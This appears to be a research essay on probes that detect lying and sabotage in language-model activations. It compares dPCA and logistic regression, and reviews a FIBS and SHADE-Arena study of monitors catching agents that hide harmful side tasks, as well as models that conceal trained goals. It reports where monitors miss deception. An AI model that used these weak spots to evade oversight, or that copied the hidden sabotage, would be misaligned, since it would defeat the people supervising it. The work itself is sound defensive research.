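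The toy example of lying and fiction gives an idea of what to expect. Lying moves the activation by (2, 1), fiction moves it by (2, −1), and each entry has noise with variance 1. The table shows the AUROC for ranking lies outside stories above honest answers inside them.

| Training data | Logistic regression | dPCA |
|---|---|---|
| Confounded: only lies occur inside stories | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Crossed: lies and honest answers occur equally in both settings | 0.84 | 0.84 |

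On confounded data, both methods use the direction (1, 0) and can't separate the two groups. On crossed data, dPCA uses (1, 1), and logistic regression finds almost the same direction. The whole improvement comes from the change in data. Still, at a threshold that flags 1% of the honest fiction, the probe catches only 18% of the lies told outside stories.

The agreement between the methods is not a coincidence. Let d be half the difference between the average lie and the average honest answer, and let C be the covariance of all the examples, with each condition weighted equally. For a target with two values, dPCA's decoder is proportional to

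(C + λI)⁻¹ d

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) with the same penalty gives the same direction. It uses the within-group covariance, which is C without the part due to the difference between the group means. Adding that part changes only the length of the weight vector.

For a yes-or-no property, dPCA on crossed data amounts to LDA on crossed data, provided the fit includes the full noise covariance. Logistic regression fits its coefficients differently but tends to give similar results when the noise is roughly normal. dPCA could still gain from giving rare conditions as much weight as common ones. A fair test would weight the conditions the same way in logistic regression, which is a standard option.

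The most likely result is therefore a large effect of data and a small effect of method. dPCA is more useful when the target has several values or changes over time, because it can then return several axes.

The averaging step is useful whichever method works best, because a developer can apply it to any probe's scores. Comparing the average scores across conditions shows how much of their variance comes from lying, the instruction, the topic and so on. In the toy example, lying accounts for half of this variance along (1, 0) and 90% along (1, 1). A developer could run this check on an existing monitor without retraining it if they have crossed test data.

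### Tests outside the training conditions

Testing a probe on new questions from the same 40 conditions would show only that it works on the variables its designers thought of. A harder test would vary something that stayed constant in training, such as whether the setting is fictional or whether anyone asked the model to lie. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) studies the second contrast. Such tests would show whether crossing some variables also makes a probe less sensitive to others.

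There is some evidence that a probe can work under conditions it wasn't trained on. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a probe on simple facts without character prompts, and it still usually ranked true answers above false ones when both followed the same character prompt. On Gemma 3 27B, its mean AUROC over 15 characters was 0.900, but its AUROC for a wizard from the Harry Potter books was 0.693. Because an average can hide a weak result like this, a test of a demixed monitor should also report the worst condition.

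To test later turns, the developer would train all four probes on the first turn and apply them, with the same weights and threshold, at the fifth, tenth and twentieth. A second round would include several turns in the training data. Comparing the two rounds would show whether crossing turn number with the other variables helps. The developer should also try the first-turn probes with a new threshold for each turn, since that may be enough if the scores only shift up or down between turns.

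Measuring recall at a 1% false-positive rate requires more honest examples than the design above provides. With 500 honest answers, a correctly set threshold produces five false alarms on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.2, so the measured rate could easily be 0.5% or 1.5%. With 10,000 harmless examples, it produces 100, give or take 10. Answers from the same conversation resemble one another, so the uncertainty should be estimated by resampling whole conversations, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did with their agents' episodes.

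### The standard to beat

A demixed monitor also has to compete with probes trained on much more data. In October 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI released Falsehoods in Broad Settings (FIBS), a collection of 163,016 conversations labelled by whether the model's last reply contains something the model believes to be false. They trained probes on up to 152,980 of these conversations for nine open-weight models from the Qwen3.5, Nemotron-3 and Kimi K3 families. Most labels depend only on the conversation. For example, a reply counts as a falsehood if it contradicts an earlier tool result. The team estimates that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

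Much of FIBS is already crossed. About three-quarters of the conversations end with a follow-up question, typically about whether the previous answer was accurate. The first answer and the reply to the follow-up can each be honest or deceptive, which gives four combinations. "Yes, I answered accurately" is a lie only if the first answer was deceptive. The label thus depends on both the first answer and the word "yes" or "no", so a probe that detects only one of them will fail on some combinations.

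Hollinsworth and colleagues compared four types of probe that read the same six layers. Their main test was SHADE-Arena, in which an AI agent uses tools to carry out a user's task. In half of the episodes, the agent's instructions also contain a harmful side task that it must hide. Another language model marks the step where the agent starts the side task, and that step and all later ones count as sabotage. After every step, the researchers insert the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", run the probe on both possible answers, and use the difference between the two scores as the alarm score. The table gives the share of sabotage steps detected at a 1% false-positive rate for the largest Nemotron-3 model and Kimi K3.

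| Probe | What it reads | How it computes a score | Nemotron-3 Ultra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | One token | One linear probe per layer, averaged | 45.6% | 16.4% |
| MLP ensemble | One token | A small neural network per layer, averaged | 39.2% | 30.5% |
| EFC (early-fusion covariance) | The whole last exchange | A linear classifier on the average of the compressed activations and on how their entries vary together | 29.1% | 64.5% |
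| Axial | The whole last exchange | A small transformer that combines information across tokens and layers | 29.9% | 61.2% |

More complex probes did not always do better. The linear ensemble came first on Nemotron-3 Ultra and last on Kimi K3. On the largest Qwen3.5 model, the EFC probe detected 73.0% of the sabotage steps and the axial probe 50.3%.

The alternative is a text monitor, a second language model that reads the agent's actions but not its reasoning. On the largest Qwen3.5 model, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the strongest text monitor. On a second test, BashArena, the best probe reached 0.980 and the strongest text monitor 0.976. The difference was much larger at a 1% false-positive rate on BashArena, where the EFC probe detected 73% of the sabotage steps and the text monitor, Claude Haiku 5.5, detected 35%. The probes also cost far less to run.

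On Kimi K3's episodes in SHADE-Arena, however, GPT-6.1 Sol detected 65.1% of the sabotage steps, slightly more than the best probe. Some commercial models also refused to judge many of the steps, which makes their ability hard to assess. Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold on the same steps they used for the results, so the recall figures apply to a deployment only if the threshold is already right for it.

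SHADE-Arena only partly separates sabotage from the instruction to sabotage. The agent already has the instruction before it starts on the side task, but those early steps count as innocent, so a probe that only detected the instruction would raise false alarms on them. SHADE-Arena includes no sabotage without an instruction.

Another of their tests covers falsehoods that nobody instructed the models to produce. Models developed in China sometimes give false answers to politically sensitive questions, and all four probes detected these with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. The test included only answers that another model had classified as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive.

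Hollinsworth and colleagues also returned to the models from *Did you lie?* that conceal a trained goal, on which earlier probes did poorly. They tested seven of these and one model of their own. The axial probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight and fell to 0.63 on the worst. More data and larger probes therefore achieved much of what we might have hoped for from demixing. But comparing the model's own probabilities of admitting and denying a falsehood worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe.

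On SHADE-Arena, the probes kept improving as the training set grew from about 3,000 conversations to the full 152,980. The crossed design has only 2,000 examples, fewer than the smallest of these sets, so a demixed monitor could do worse than a probe trained on FIBS just because it has less data. A fairer first comparison would train the same linear probe on the crossed examples and on a random sample of 2,000 FIBS conversations. If the crossed examples do better, the next step is to add them to the full collection and measure whether recall at 1% false positives still rises.

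On Kimi K3, the linear ensemble had an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.98 for the probes that read the whole exchange. This suggests a limit for any linear decoder that reads one token. If the useful information is spread over many tokens, demixing the activation at one of them can't recover the information in the others.
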